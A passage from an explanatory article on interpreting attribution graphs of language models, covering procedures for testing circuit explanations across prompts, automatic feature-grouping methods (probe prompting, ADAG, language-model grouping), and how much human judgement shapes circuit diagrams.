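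Zhao and colleagues also found that the patterns are specific to each kind of task, so a classifier trained on arithmetic hasn't learned to recognize faulty reasoning in general. They run the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and their graphs have no error nodes, so some of the signal may come from steps that the transcoders reconstruct badly. They report correcting some faulty reasoning by changing individual features, but to do this they had to examine particular nodes as well as the shape of the graph.

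Another way to compare shapes, borrowed from systems biology, is to count small recurring subgraphs called motifs. A common motif is the feedforward loop, in which one node affects another both directly and through a third. The Dallas graph has one if "Dallas" supports "say Austin" both directly and through "Texas". In an informal analysis of 99 graphs from Neuronpedia, feedforward loops were more common in every graph than in randomly rewired graphs, whether the prompt was about arithmetic, code or safety.

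The excess of feedforward loops may be partly due to how the random graphs were built. The same analysis found that pairs of nodes with arrows in both directions were rarer in the attribution graphs than in the random graphs. Attribution graphs can't contain such pairs because their edges only run forward, and random graphs built under the same rule couldn't contain them either. The random graphs therefore seem to have included backward edges.

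Even with a reliable count, we could learn little about any one answer. After adjustment for graph size, different kinds of task had nearly the same motif profiles, with cosine similarities of at least 0.90. A graph could have the same shape whether the model identifies Texas or the wrong state. Unlabelled comparisons are more useful for choosing which graphs to open, such as outliers. They can also show that two sets of prompts differ, but labels are still needed to find out what the difference means.

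### A procedure for new prompts

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before running interventions. It similarly helps to write down a prediction before looking at graphs for other prompts, because a person with ten new graphs and no written prediction will probably find something in each that resembles the first graph.

1. Write the claim with its scope, such as "When asked for the capital of the state containing a US city, this model represents the state and uses it to choose the capital."
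2. Write down what should recur. For other Texan cities, the original "Texas" features should be active. For Oakland, they should be inactive, and features for California should have the same role. Decide in advance whether a different layer or position would still count.
3. Vary one thing at a time. Change the city, then the wording, then the language. Add controls that don't need the intermediate step, such as a prompt that already names the state.
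4. Run every prompt and record the model's answer before making any graphs. Keep the prompts it gets wrong.
5. Check whether the original features are active on each prompt. Then make new graphs with the same transcoders and pruning settings, and check whether the features, or others in the same role, have much influence.
6. Move a group between prompts. Replace "Texas" with "California" in the new wordings and languages, at a strength chosen beforehand, and see whether the answer becomes "Sacramento" or its translation.
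7. Report the result for every prompt, including those whose graphs were unreadable.

With circuit-tracer, the first part of step 5 takes a few lines. This code prints the highest activation of three "Texas" features anywhere in each prompt:

```
texas = [(20, 15589), (19, 7477), (16, 25)]

for p in prompts:
    logits, acts = model.get_activations(p)
    print(p, [float(acts[layer, :, f].max()) for layer, f in texas])
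```

The failures in step 4 matter because a feature that is equally active when the model is wrong can't by itself explain why the model is right. Hanna and Ameisen compared correct and incorrect answers on their "a" or "an" task, which has 458 descriptions of professions and objects. When the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models wrongly chose "a", they had far fewer planning features active than when they correctly chose "an". The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases, so its mistakes must have another cause. Someone who traced only correct answers would have missed this difference between the models.

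The number of prompts limits how general the claim can be. If the mechanism recurs on all of n prompts, chosen at random from the kind the claim covers, the lowest recurrence rate that a 95% confidence bound allows is:

```
lowest rate = 0.05^(1/n)

n = 3:    37%
n = 12:   78%
n = 30:   90%
```

An explanation could therefore succeed on three prompts out of three even if the model uses that mechanism on well under half of such prompts. Labeling thirty graphs by hand is a lot of work, though Patel and colleagues handled 100 prompts about capitals by having a language model group the features. Someone with less time can do steps 4 and 6 on all thirty prompts, which requires no new graphs, and then label graphs only for a random few prompts and for those where the prediction failed.

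## Automating the labels and the groups

Testing an explanation on thirty prompts takes much less work if a program labels and groups the features. Three recent methods do this, and they differ mainly in their criteria for grouping features. Probe prompting compares the features' activations on a few new texts. *ADAG* compares which words of the prompt the features depend on and which answers they support. Patel and colleagues have a language model sort written descriptions of the features. People still shape the result in each case, but mostly in advance, by writing rules or instructions that apply to every graph.

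### Probe prompting

One prompt often leaves a feature's role unclear. In a Dallas graph, feature 74108 of layer 20 is active at "is", so it might detect that word or promote whatever comes next. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) address this by testing each feature on several short texts, which they call probes. On the probes, this feature was active at several function words ("is", "the" and "as"), and by far most strongly at a "the" directly before "capital". Their program therefore named it "Say (capital)". The feature was also active before "Austin", so "say a capital city" might fit just as well.

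The method first appeared in November 2025, and the figures here come from the version of June 2026. It has five steps:

1. Take a graph from Neuronpedia, made with cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, and keep the features that account for 95% of the influence.
2. Have a language model list the main concepts in the prompt and its answer, then write four or five probes about them. One probe for Dallas is "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
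3. Record how active each feature is at every token of every probe.
4. Give each feature a role by fixed rules.
5. Merge the features that have the same role and the same name.

The program tries the rules for step 4 in order and applies the first that fits:

| Order | The feature's behaviour on the probes | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It peaks on one word only, in at least 80% of the probes | Detector for that word |
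| 2 | It is in layer 7 or later and peaks almost only on function words | "Say X" |
| 3 | It is active across much of each probe | Relationship |
| 4 | At least half its peaks are on content words, or it is in layers 0 to 3 | Concept, or word detector in the early layers |
| 5 | None of these | Left out |

Rule 3 divides the gap between a feature's peak and average activation by the peak. A feature with a peak of 10 and an average of 6 scores 0.4, which is below the 0.45 cut-off, so it counts as a relationship feature.

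Word detectors and concept features are named after the content word on which they are most active. A "say X" feature is named after a content word within seven tokens of its peak, usually after it. Neuronpedia's interface can display the finished groups.

Because the rules are explicit, a reader can trace any feature's role to particular numbers and disagree with them. But the names can only come from words in the prompt and the probes. If a feature responds to southern states in general but no probe mentions the South, the feature will probably peak on "Texas" and join the "Texas" group. The language model that writes the probes includes "Texas" because it predicts that step, so its prediction can influence the grouping much as a human annotator's expectations would.

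Birardi and Paulo set the thresholds by hand on a few pilot graphs. Moving any one of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features, so the exact values matter little. The choice of four roles is more debatable, since standard clustering methods found eight to thirteen types of feature in the same measurements. The list of 87 function words is in English, and the method failed on a French prompt until the researchers added French function words.

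### Swapping one answer for another

A good label should predict what happens when someone changes the group. Birardi and Paulo test this by swapping entities inside the model. When the question is about Fort Wayne, Indiana, they multiply the Indiana groups by −2, add the Minnesota groups at 20 times their original activation, and check whether the model names Saint Paul. They let attention respond to the change, which makes this a harder test than most tests in the earlier sections.

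They ran it on four kinds of question, each with three sets of groups. For state capitals, the sets are the city, the state and the capital. They tried all seven combinations of the three sets, searched for a better strength when the standard one failed, and reported the best result for each pair.

They also used two baselines. The first replaces the labelled features with random ones from the same layers, in the same number, and takes the best of three random sets. The second ignores the labels and uses the features with the most influence, adding them in order until their total matches that of the labelled features:

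```
K = the smallest number for which
    influence(1) + influence(2) + … + influence(K)  ≥  influence of the labelled features
```

If the labelled features had a total influence of 0.060, and the top-ranked features had 0.030, 0.020 and 0.015, then K would be 3. The program calculates K separately for the features it suppresses and those it adds. Both baselines get the same search for a better strength.

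| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The last column doesn't always cover the same pairs as the others. For paintings, it covers 56 pairs. The labelled groups succeeded on 16.1% of them, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.23). For founders, an appendix gives the labelled groups' success rate in this comparison as 50.0% instead of 41.7%. The appendix lists 132 pairs, but the percentages fit 90 pairs, with 45 successes for the labelled groups and one for the most influential features. The 50.0% and 41.7% figures therefore probably describe different sets of pairs.

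The 72.8% for capitals is the success rate after choosing the best combination for each pair, which requires knowing the right answer. Using the state and capital groups every time, at the standard strength, gave 43.6%. Adding the city groups lowered the rate to 31.5%. The labelled groups also had more attempts than either baseline, but this can't explain most of the gap, because a single fixed combination did far better than the baselines did with more than one attempt.

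A stricter baseline would match both the number of features and their influence. The random sets match only the number, and the most influential features reach the same total influence with fewer features. A test on the Dallas graph helps fill this gap by showing that the grouping matters a great deal even when the features are the same. In an early version, the researchers used the labels to divide the 200 most influential features into sets and tried the combinations. 82% of the swaps succeeded, compared with 2% when they used the same 200 features as a single set.

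The results also support the earlier point that making an answer disappear is weak evidence. For books, the random features removed the original author from the output in 88% of cases, compared with 64% for the labelled groups. But the random features never produced the new author.

The Dallas graph also allowed a comparison with a person. The program put 458 features into eight groups, while the human annotator put about 21 into five. The researchers used both to turn questions about the other 49 states into questions about Texas:

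| Features added | States on which the model named Austin | Average number added |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 | 100 |
| Human groups with the labels shuffled | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

A difference of two states is too small to favour either side. The person's groups worked about as well with far fewer features, so they seem to include the ones that matter most. But this tested only half of a human grouping, because the features to suppress came from the automatic groups in every row.

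The automatic diagram also scores higher on completeness (0.83 against 0.70) and replacement (0.53 against 0.30), as expected with over twenty times as many features. The transcoders may differ too, since Neuronpedia lists the human-annotated graph under its per-layer set.

These tests all use questions with one intermediate step, and the method's consistency varies among them. When the same feature appeared in the graphs for two different cities, the program put it in an unrelated group in the second graph 7% of the time. For book characters, the rate was 40%, perhaps because the program has trouble matching literary names.

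### Grouping neurons by their causes and effects

*ADAG* traces the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct directly, so it doesn't need transcoders. It relies on the same researchers' earlier finding that neuron circuits were about as sparse as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. The neurons are part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error to account for. But many neurons are polysemantic, which makes their top example texts a poor guide to their role.

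The program freezes the model's nonlinear operations at their values on the prompt and runs a backward pass from the five most likely next tokens. It scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient, and keeps the neuron if its score is above 0.5% of the combined logits. It then calculates two lists for each neuron that remains, which together form its attribution profile:

```
input(n, i)  = x(i) · ∂a(n)/∂x(i)         for each token i of the prompt
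output(n, j) = a(n) · ∂logit(j)/∂a(n)     for each likely next token j
```

Here a(n) is the neuron's activation and x(i) is the embedding of token i. The first list gives the part of the neuron's activation that comes from each word of the prompt. The second gives the amount the neuron adds to the logit of each possible answer. A neuron that acts like a "Texas" feature might get most of its activation from "Dallas", add 1.5 to the "Austin" logit and subtract 0.2 from the "Sacramento" logit.

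These lists include effects that the usual evidence misses. Example texts lead readers to focus on the words near a highlighted token, but after the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens are less and less able to explain a neuron's activation. The list of promoted tokens covers only the direct effect at the neuron's own position, but in layer 0, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position more than half the time.

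To compare two neurons, the program calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists. It replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean:

```
similarity = 2 · s_in · s_out / (s_in + s_out)
```

Two neurons count as similar only if both their inputs and their outputs are similar, because the program combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean. If the inputs have a similarity of 0.9 and the outputs only 0.1, the score is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.50. If the output similarity is instead −0.6, the score is 0, while an ordinary average would be 0.15. The program averages the score over all the prompts on which both neurons appear.

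It then groups the neurons by spectral clustering, which treats them as a network with a link between each pair, as strong as their similarity. From the matrix S of similarities, the program calculates another matrix:

```
L = I − D^(−1/2) · S · D^(−1/2)
```

I is the identity matrix, and D contains each neuron's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues serve as coordinates that place strongly linked neurons close together. K-means clustering then divides the neurons into k groups.

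The researchers compared this with applying k-means directly to the attribution profiles. With 16 clusters on a set of questions about state capitals, they got these results:

| Measure | *ADAG* | k-means alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same cluster with opposite effects | 0.1% | 14.4% |
| Variation in cluster size (lower is more even) | 0.34 | 2.97 |
| Silhouette score (higher is better separated) | 0.07 | −0.06 |

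The first row shows a clear improvement, but the measure is lenient. It counts a pair only if the two neurons have opposite effects on every answer, so it doesn't count a pair with opposite effects on "Austin" but matching effects on "Dallas". The silhouette score can range from −1 to 1, and at 0.07 many neurons are barely closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. With 64 clusters, the score rises to 0.19.

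A person chooses the number of clusters. The researchers used 64 for capitals, 256 for addition and 20 for a set of prompts about medical advice. This number determines how finely the diagram divides the circuit, much as the choice of which boxes to merge does in manual grouping.

More clusters wouldn't necessarily separate the steps in the Dallas example. Even with 64 clusters, the diagram has a single cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", while the human grouping of the same circuit kept "Dallas" and "Texas" apart. The difference probably arises because the attribution profiles record the two ends of a path but not the order of the neurons along it. A "Dallas" neuron and a "Texas" neuron can both get their input from the word "Dallas" and both support "Austin", so a cause and its consequence can have similar profiles.

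### Scoring the descriptions

After grouping the neurons, *ADAG* uses language models to describe each cluster. One model receives prompts with the most important tokens highlighted and writes a description. Another is given only the description and the plain prompts, and predicts how strongly the cluster depends on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values, where 1 is perfect. A similar procedure produces a separate description of the cluster's effect on the answers.

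On eight groups that people had made for the Dallas circuit, the researchers compared these descriptions with an expert's:

| What the description covers | Expert | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Outputs | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison favours the automatic method, because each of its scores is the best of 20 attempts, chosen by that same score, whereas the expert probably wrote only one description per group. The advantage on outputs may still be real, because a person might find it tedious to summarise the output data, which consist of many small numbers for many possible answers.

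A high score also doesn't guarantee that a person can use the description. Among the input descriptions for the 64 automatic clusters, one begins with the non-word "mustacheardownloader", and the one for "Dallas Texas" mentions "hard drinks". Another language model condenses each cluster's two descriptions into a short label, and these labels hide such problems. The model's instructions include an example in which a cluster that depends mainly on "Dallas" gets the label "Texas", so the labels for the capitals circuit aren't fully independent of what people already believed about it.

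Steering gave mixed results. Removing most of the capitals clusters had little effect, but removing "Dallas Texas" greatly lowered the probability of "Austin", and removing the cluster for the first token of capital names made the model answer "Texas". In the medical set, the model sometimes gave unsafe advice, and changing single clusters made this much more or much less common. But removing or doubling any single cluster did not change the top answer for the sum 18 + 24. Many clusters may contribute to addition, so that no single one is essential.

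### Sorting descriptions with a language model

The simplest of the three methods uses neither probes nor attribution profiles. Patel and colleagues start from a pruned graph of per-layer transcoder features for Gemma-2-2B. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. The same model then groups the descriptions in three passes:

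1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes groups and names them. It can leave features ungrouped.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each to an existing group, to a new group (which should be rare), or to none.
3. It reviews the whole grouping, merges groups that mean the same thing on this prompt, moves misplaced features and drops irrelevant groups.

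In each pass, the model also receives the prompt and the three most likely next tokens, but not a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its edges. It therefore has no information about whether two features with the same description affect the answer differently, as the two "green" features did in the study by Goel and colleagues. A graph of 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and one of about 585 features about 60 cents.

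The researchers ran the pipeline on the 100 capitals prompts described earlier and checked whether the finished graph had a group for the state or country. It did on 97 prompts. On two others, the graph contained suitable features, but the pipeline didn't group them. In the remaining case, mentioned earlier, the pruned graph had no such feature.

They also steered these groups by constrained patching. Removing a group lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling it raised that probability, even on prompts the model had got wrong. The doubling result is more informative, because extra activity in an unrelated group would be unlikely to help the model answer correctly. But the test didn't include the kind of swap that Birardi and Paulo used, so a group of "say Austin" features mislabeled "Texas" would also have passed both parts.

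The researchers repeated the capitals test on MLP neurons, which they traced with the code for *ADAG*. The pipeline put 60.2% of transcoder features into groups but only 21.6% of neurons. Part of this gap may arise because each graph kept about 148 neurons but only 45 features, and the extra neurons probably matter less. For a question about Burlington, the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont but the neuron graph did not. Individual neurons seem harder to group by their example texts, which is a good reason to group them by attribution profile instead.

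### How the groups compare with a person's

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with human ones on 15 graphs that people had annotated for circuit-tracer. For every group, a language model wrote a summary based on the descriptions of its members. Another model then used the summary in two tests:

- In feature detection, it had to pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to the group.
- In text detection, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate features in the group.

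| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 |
| Pipeline, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 89 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The researchers conclude that the automatic groups are at least as interpretable as the human ones. When they used models from Google and Anthropic as judges, the automatic groups still scored higher on feature detection, but the human groups scored slightly higher on text detection with both judges.

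The 14-point lead in feature detection probably overstates the pipeline's advantage. The pipeline groups features by their written descriptions, and the test measures whether a language model can match those descriptions. A person may have grouped two features because they connect to the same later nodes, which the test doesn't measure. Text detection uses the example texts instead of the descriptions, and on that test the pipeline and the manual groups score almost the same.

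The tests could also put human groups at a disadvantage because the wrong options come from features that the annotator left ungrouped. A person groups about 34 features in a graph that may have 585, so the rest could easily include more features about Texas. If one of these appears as a wrong option for the "Texas" group, the judge has no good reason to reject it. When the pipeline groups the whole graph, it has already collected most of the Texas features. This may explain why its score rises from 81.9% for the top 200 features to 93.4% for all of them, although the groups also become much larger.

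Addition provides the best evidence that these scores don't measure whether a group matches the mechanism. The researchers ran the pipeline on about 200 sums and had a language model sort the names of the resulting 1,885 groups:

| What the name refers to | Share of groups |
|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign | 65% |
| A number that the model might say next | 29% |
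| A step in the arithmetic | 1% |
| Something else | 5% |

On a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% in feature detection and 70% in text detection. A group called "plus sign" is easy to recognise and matches its name, but it doesn't show how the model adds. From the scores alone, a reader would think the method had worked about as well as on the other prompts.

The pipeline may be only part of the reason for the failure. The researchers expected to find the two paths that earlier work had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the last digit and one for the size of the sum, but Gemma-2-2B may add differently. Also, in the two examples they show, the model predicts only the first digit of the answer, and it can usually do that without computing the last digit. The size path should still have appeared, but no group in those examples has a name that suggests it.

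*ADAG* did better at finding structure in addition, though in a different model. It used all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found clusters such as "sums near 42". Across all the sums, this cluster's attribution was strong mainly where the total was near 40 or 140. A language model given five ordinary texts for each feature has no comparable evidence.

### Human conventions in the instructions

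The language model in this pipeline doesn't work out for itself what a good supernode is. Patel and colleagues give it several pages of instructions, which include many of the conventions that human annotators follow:

- Keep features that promote a word separate from features that represent it.
- Leave out features for punctuation, prepositions and sentence structure, with rare exceptions.
- Merge concepts if the difference between them doesn't matter on this prompt.
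- Drop a group if it has no clear connection to the prompt or the answer.

It is therefore not surprising that the groups look like ones a person would make. The instructions also make the pipeline less likely to find something unexpected. They give "containment verb" as an example of a group to dissolve because it describes grammar. But in "the state containing Dallas", "containing" specifies how the state relates to Dallas, so a feature for it could be an important part of the circuit.

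Other examples in the instructions mention California, neighbouring states and nearby countries. The researchers seem to have written the instructions with questions about capitals in mind, so 97 out of 100 is probably better than one should expect on unfamiliar prompts. The instructions also require group names to come from the feature descriptions and not from the prompt, a useful safeguard that makes it harder for the model to name a group "Texas" just because the explanation needs a Texas group.

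Human groups are not necessarily the right standard. The annotators may have missed features or grouped them to fit a familiar explanation, and an automatic method that copied their groups perfectly would repeat those mistakes. A better comparison would be to steer the human and automatic groups and see which predict the model's responses more accurately. The Dallas comparison by Birardi and Paulo comes closest to this, but it covers only one human-annotated graph.

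### Searching a thousand graphs

Automated annotation makes it practical to look for interesting circuits without choosing the prompt first. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. They chose passages for which Gemma-2-2B predicts the next word correctly but with no more than 80% confidence, and left out predictable words such as "the". GPT-5.4 then rated each annotated graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including hidden intermediate concepts and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers used the ratings to select ten graphs, read them, and judged two to be interesting.

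In the first, the model continues "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph has groups for rivers and streams, although the passage doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest the river features reflect planning. But "North Fork" is a common river name, so the features might represent only what the phrase usually means. Showing planning would require suppressing the river features and checking whether the model chooses a different word.

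The second passage describes a film and ends at "the Academy Award for Best", which the model completes with "Animated". Its other likely answers are also award categories, and the graph has a separate group of features for each. The model therefore seems to prepare several possible answers at once.

Finding two interesting graphs after reading ten is a good use of the researchers' time, but it doesn't show how well the filter works. They didn't report reading a random ten for comparison, and nobody knows how many of the other 990 graphs were worth reading. The filter is also limited to what the annotations contain. If the pipeline had annotated a thousand sums, nearly all the groups would have had names like "plus sign", and the rating model would have had little basis for selecting any of them.

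For now, an automatic grouping is most useful as a first draft. Someone with a single unusual prompt could start with the language-model pipeline, which needs only a graph and costs a few cents. Someone with many prompts of the same form could use probe prompting or attribution profiles, which make better use of the differences between the prompts. In either case, they should compare the features' edges within each group that the explanation depends on, because none of the three methods uses the edges between features to form groups.

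## How much of the explanation is human judgement

In the automatic methods, human decisions are written into rules and instructions that readers can at least look up. The decisions behind a hand-made diagram are harder to find. Ameisen and colleagues describe most of theirs for the "DAG" acronym circuit in 18L, so readers can separate what the program computed from what people supplied.

### The decisions behind one diagram

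In this table, "computed" means a program returns the same result whenever it gets the same inputs. "Convention" means a rule or setting that people chose for many prompts at once, and "judged" means someone looked at the material and decided.

| Decision | Acronym circuit | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An invented organisation, with the text cut off after "(N" | Judged |
| Target | "DAG" alone, the model's own completion | Judged |
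| Transcoders | Cross-layer, with a sparsity that gave readable graphs | Judged |
| Attention patterns | Fixed at their values on the prompt | Convention |
| Activations and edge weights | Taken from the local replacement model | Computed |
| Pruning thresholds | 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges | Convention |
| Labels | Names based on example texts, tokens and neighbours | Judged |
| Groups | For example, three "digital" features in one box | Judged |
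| Edge weights between groups | A formula applied to the chosen groups | Computed |
| Edges on display | The ones that support the account | Judged |
| Omitted nodes | Everything outside the boxes | Judged |
| Steering strength | −1 for every group, with −5 in a further test | Judged |
| Steering layers | The range with the largest effect on "DAG" | Convention |
| Effects of steering | Measured in the original model | Computed |

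Counting the rows wouldn't give the human share of the explanation, because splitting one row into two would change the count. Some of the computed rows also depend on rows that involve human judgement. For example, a formula gives the weight of an edge between two groups, but only after a person has formed the groups. In the invented Dallas graph, moving a single feature lowered the weight of the "Dallas"-to-"Texas" edge from 0.80 to 0.20.

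Human preferences affect the features before anyone opens a graph. Ameisen and colleagues generally aimed for transcoders averaging around a hundred or a few hundred active features per token, because early trials suggested that this gave interpretable results in their viewer. This is sensible for a tool built for people, but a sparser transcoder usually reconstructs the model less accurately, so some of the model's activity may end up in error nodes to keep the graph readable.

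The researchers chose which edges to display in the multiple-choice graph about the Second World War. To keep the diagram simple, they left out a direct path involving the token "B" and another through a "say B" feature. They mention this in the text, but someone who saw only the picture would think the answer had a single source of support.

The Dallas diagram for Claude 3.5 Haiku involved further decisions. Lindsey and colleagues pruned their published graphs an extra time and tagged some key nodes by hand to keep them. A node's presence in one of these graphs therefore doesn't prove it had enough influence to survive pruning. The researchers also combined the error nodes from all layers into one per token, which makes the graph tidier but hides the layer at which the transcoder failed.

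One of the Texas features in that example activates on text about law and government in Texas. The researchers consider its legal side unimportant for this prompt. They may be right, but a state capital houses the state's government, so the legal side could be part of why the feature supports "Austin". Suppressing the feature on a question about the largest city in Texas would help show whether the legal side matters.

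The researchers noticed a late feature that makes the model less likely to output "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely next word. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence but aren't sure. A diagram of the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin has no obvious place for this feature, even though it acts directly on the answer.

### How long a graph takes

Patel and colleagues write that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours, citing Lindsey and colleagues, who make a narrower claim. Lindsey and colleagues say that when their method works, a trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and "the overall picture is usually clear within 1–2 hours", though validation can take longer.

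The figure is the time an expert needs to understand a successful graph. It excludes the time spent completing the labels, running interventions and studying unsuccessful graphs. A beginner would probably need longer, since the researchers warn that their interface takes some time to learn.

Failed graphs add a lot to the cost. If about a quarter of prompts give satisfying insight, a share that Lindsey and colleagues call difficult to quantify precisely, each success comes with an average of three failures. Suppose that a researcher gives up on a failed graph after half an hour and needs an hour and a half for a successful one:

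```
time per successful circuit = 3 × 0.5 + 1.5 = 3 hours
```

The half-hour is a made-up figure, but the calculation shows how the total time could be twice that spent on the successful graph, even before any interventions.

The researchers judged for themselves which graphs were "satisfying", so the share of one quarter doesn't measure accuracy either. A graph could satisfy them and still be wrong, or disappoint them because the mechanism it accurately showed was dull.

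### How much of the graph a person uses

Patel and colleagues provide numbers for a rough estimate. In 15 graphs that people had annotated for circuit-tracer, the human groups contained an average of 33.7 features. With pruning at 0.7, the same study's graphs had about 585 features each:

```
33.7 / 585 = 5.8%
```

The annotators grouped 34 features, roughly 6% of those kept at a threshold of 0.7. They may have used another threshold. The link to the annotated Dallas graph, for example, sets it to 0.6, which keeps fewer features and would make the human share larger. The 34 features would be less than 0.5% of the 7,500 that circuit-tracer can keep before pruning.

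The estimate also counts only grouped features. In the Dallas graph, the annotator pinned seven nodes without grouping them and may have opened and rejected many others. The remaining 94% therefore includes both features that somebody considered and features that nobody looked at, and the finished diagram doesn't distinguish between them.

A small share of the features can still include most of the important concepts. When the automatic pipeline processed the whole graph, it grouped six times as many features as the people did but put them into only 8.3 groups on average, compared with 6.6 for the people. Most of the extra features joined groups the pipeline had already formed from the most influential features. This suggests that people leave out many features that would fit their groups but relatively few whole concepts, although the two sets of groups may not match.

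Features missing from a supernode matter most when someone intervenes on it. If a "Texas" supernode contains only half the relevant features, the other half stay active when someone suppresses it. They may then need a stronger steering factor, or may wrongly conclude that Texas has little effect on the answer.

### Coherence and sufficiency

Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure whether the features in each group belong together (coherence) or whether their diagrams contain enough to explain the answer (sufficiency).

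The researchers who group the features leave readers to check the groups. They consider interpretability a qualitative property and think looking at features in action is the best way to judge it. This is reasonable for finding a feature that doesn't belong, because a reader can open the members of a "Texas" group and notice one about cattle. It works less well for finding a feature that is missing from the group, since the reader would have to search the rest of the graph. The reader has also seen the group's name before opening its members, which makes the name seem to fit. At two minutes each, checking 34 features would take more than an hour, so most readers won't do it.

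A coherence score would help with part of this, but it wouldn't replace the reader's judgement, as the high-scoring but uninformative addition groups showed.

Sufficiency is not measured because the people who simplify the diagrams deliberately leave out parts that are necessary but "boring". These omissions could lower a diagram's sufficiency score even when they are good editing choices.

That is a good argument against ranking diagrams by their scores. It is a weaker argument against publishing the scores, because a person can calculate them at each stage and show where the losses occur. Suppose someone prunes the toy graph from the pruning section at 0.9 and then draws only "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin":

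| Stage | Replacement score | Loss at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 0.80 | 0.20, from transcoder errors |
| After pruning | 0.80 | None |
| Finished diagram | 0.50 | 0.30, from the person's omissions |

The annotator could explain that the missing 0.30 passes through "say a capital", and readers could decide whether leaving it out was reasonable. Birardi and Paulo calculated a replacement score of 0.30 for the human-annotated Dallas diagram, so the measurement is practical, but the score alone doesn't separate what the annotator omitted from what the transcoders missed.

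Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more principled way to identify the uninteresting parts of a graph: compare a family of prompts and ignore the features present in all of them. The result would depend on the family. If the prompts were all questions about state capitals, features for "capital" and "say a capital" would probably be present every time, so the rule would delete half of the Dallas circuit. If they were different questions about Dallas, the rule would probably keep those features and delete "Dallas" instead. Someone would still have to choose the family according to what they wanted to explain.

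### Would two people draw the same diagram?

Patel and colleagues and *ADAG* both compare human annotations with automatic ones, but neither had several people annotate the same graph independently. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a study, or a controlled study of how people use the viewers. Lindsey and colleagues call their interactive interface essential, but their evidence is their own experience with it.

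*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* relies on human experts and describes a human-annotated circuit as the most accurate representation of a model's mechanism. Supporting that claim would require a standard of accuracy that didn't come from human annotators. It would also help to know whether different experts arrive at the same circuit.

Criticism from outside Anthropic includes *ADAG*, which argues that interpretation in all earlier circuit tracing was ad hoc and points out that nobody had established what properties a good supernode should have. The paper proposes an automatic replacement, which is a reason to stress the problem, but the second point is hard to dispute. Without agreed criteria, two annotators can disagree without either being wrong.

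The best available hint comes from eight graphs for which Patel and colleagues show the human and automatic groups side by side. Both versions usually contain the main route, such as the one from Michael Jordan to basketball. They differ more outside that route. For example, the pipeline made a separate group for the Spanish context of one prompt and a "say football" group that competes with the answer to another. Neither group appears to have a counterpart in the human version.

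Two of the graphs concern the season after spring, with one prompt in French and the other in Spanish. The human annotation of one graph has a group for predicting "summer", while that of the other has only a broad group for seasons and times of year. The two graphs may contain different features, or the annotator may have made a different choice the second time. Having several people annotate both graphs would help distinguish these explanations.

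A proper agreement study could work like this:

1. Choose about 30 prompts at random from those that the model answers correctly, including prompts whose graphs look unpromising. Prepare one pruned graph for each.
2. Give every graph to at least three trained people, with the same written question. They work separately and can't see any intervention results.
3. Ask each person for their pinned nodes, groups, names and arrows, and for predictions about a fixed set of interventions. Allow "no clear circuit" as an answer.
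4. In a third of the graphs, shuffle the edges but keep them all pointing forward, and leave the evidence for each feature unchanged. Tell people that some graphs are altered, but not which ones.
5. Have each person repeat a few graphs a month later, to measure how far they agree with themselves.
6. Run the interventions on the original model and score the predictions for the unaltered graphs.

Step 4 directly tests whether people are telling a story that the graph doesn't support. A shuffled Dallas graph still contains features for Dallas, Texas and Austin, but its edges no longer show how they affect each other. Anyone who still draws the usual path from Dallas through Texas to Austin has relied on expectation instead of the graph.

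For the choice of features, the study could divide the number that two people both selected by the number that at least one of them selected. If both picked 34 of 585 features at random, they would share about two:

```
expected shared features = 34² / 585 ≈ 2
expected overlap         = 2 / (34 + 34 − 2) ≈ 3%
```

An overlap of 33%, or 17 shared features, would be far above chance, although each person would have missed half of the features the other chose.

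Agreement on groups needs more care, because most pairs of features belong in different groups. Suppose two people select the same 34 features and each makes six groups of five and one of four. Of the 561 possible pairs, only 66 are in the same group. Two random groupings of these sizes would agree on about 79% of the pairs, mostly by keeping them apart. The score should therefore subtract chance agreement:

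```
adjusted agreement = (observed − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79)
```

With this adjustment, 90% raw agreement becomes 0.52, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

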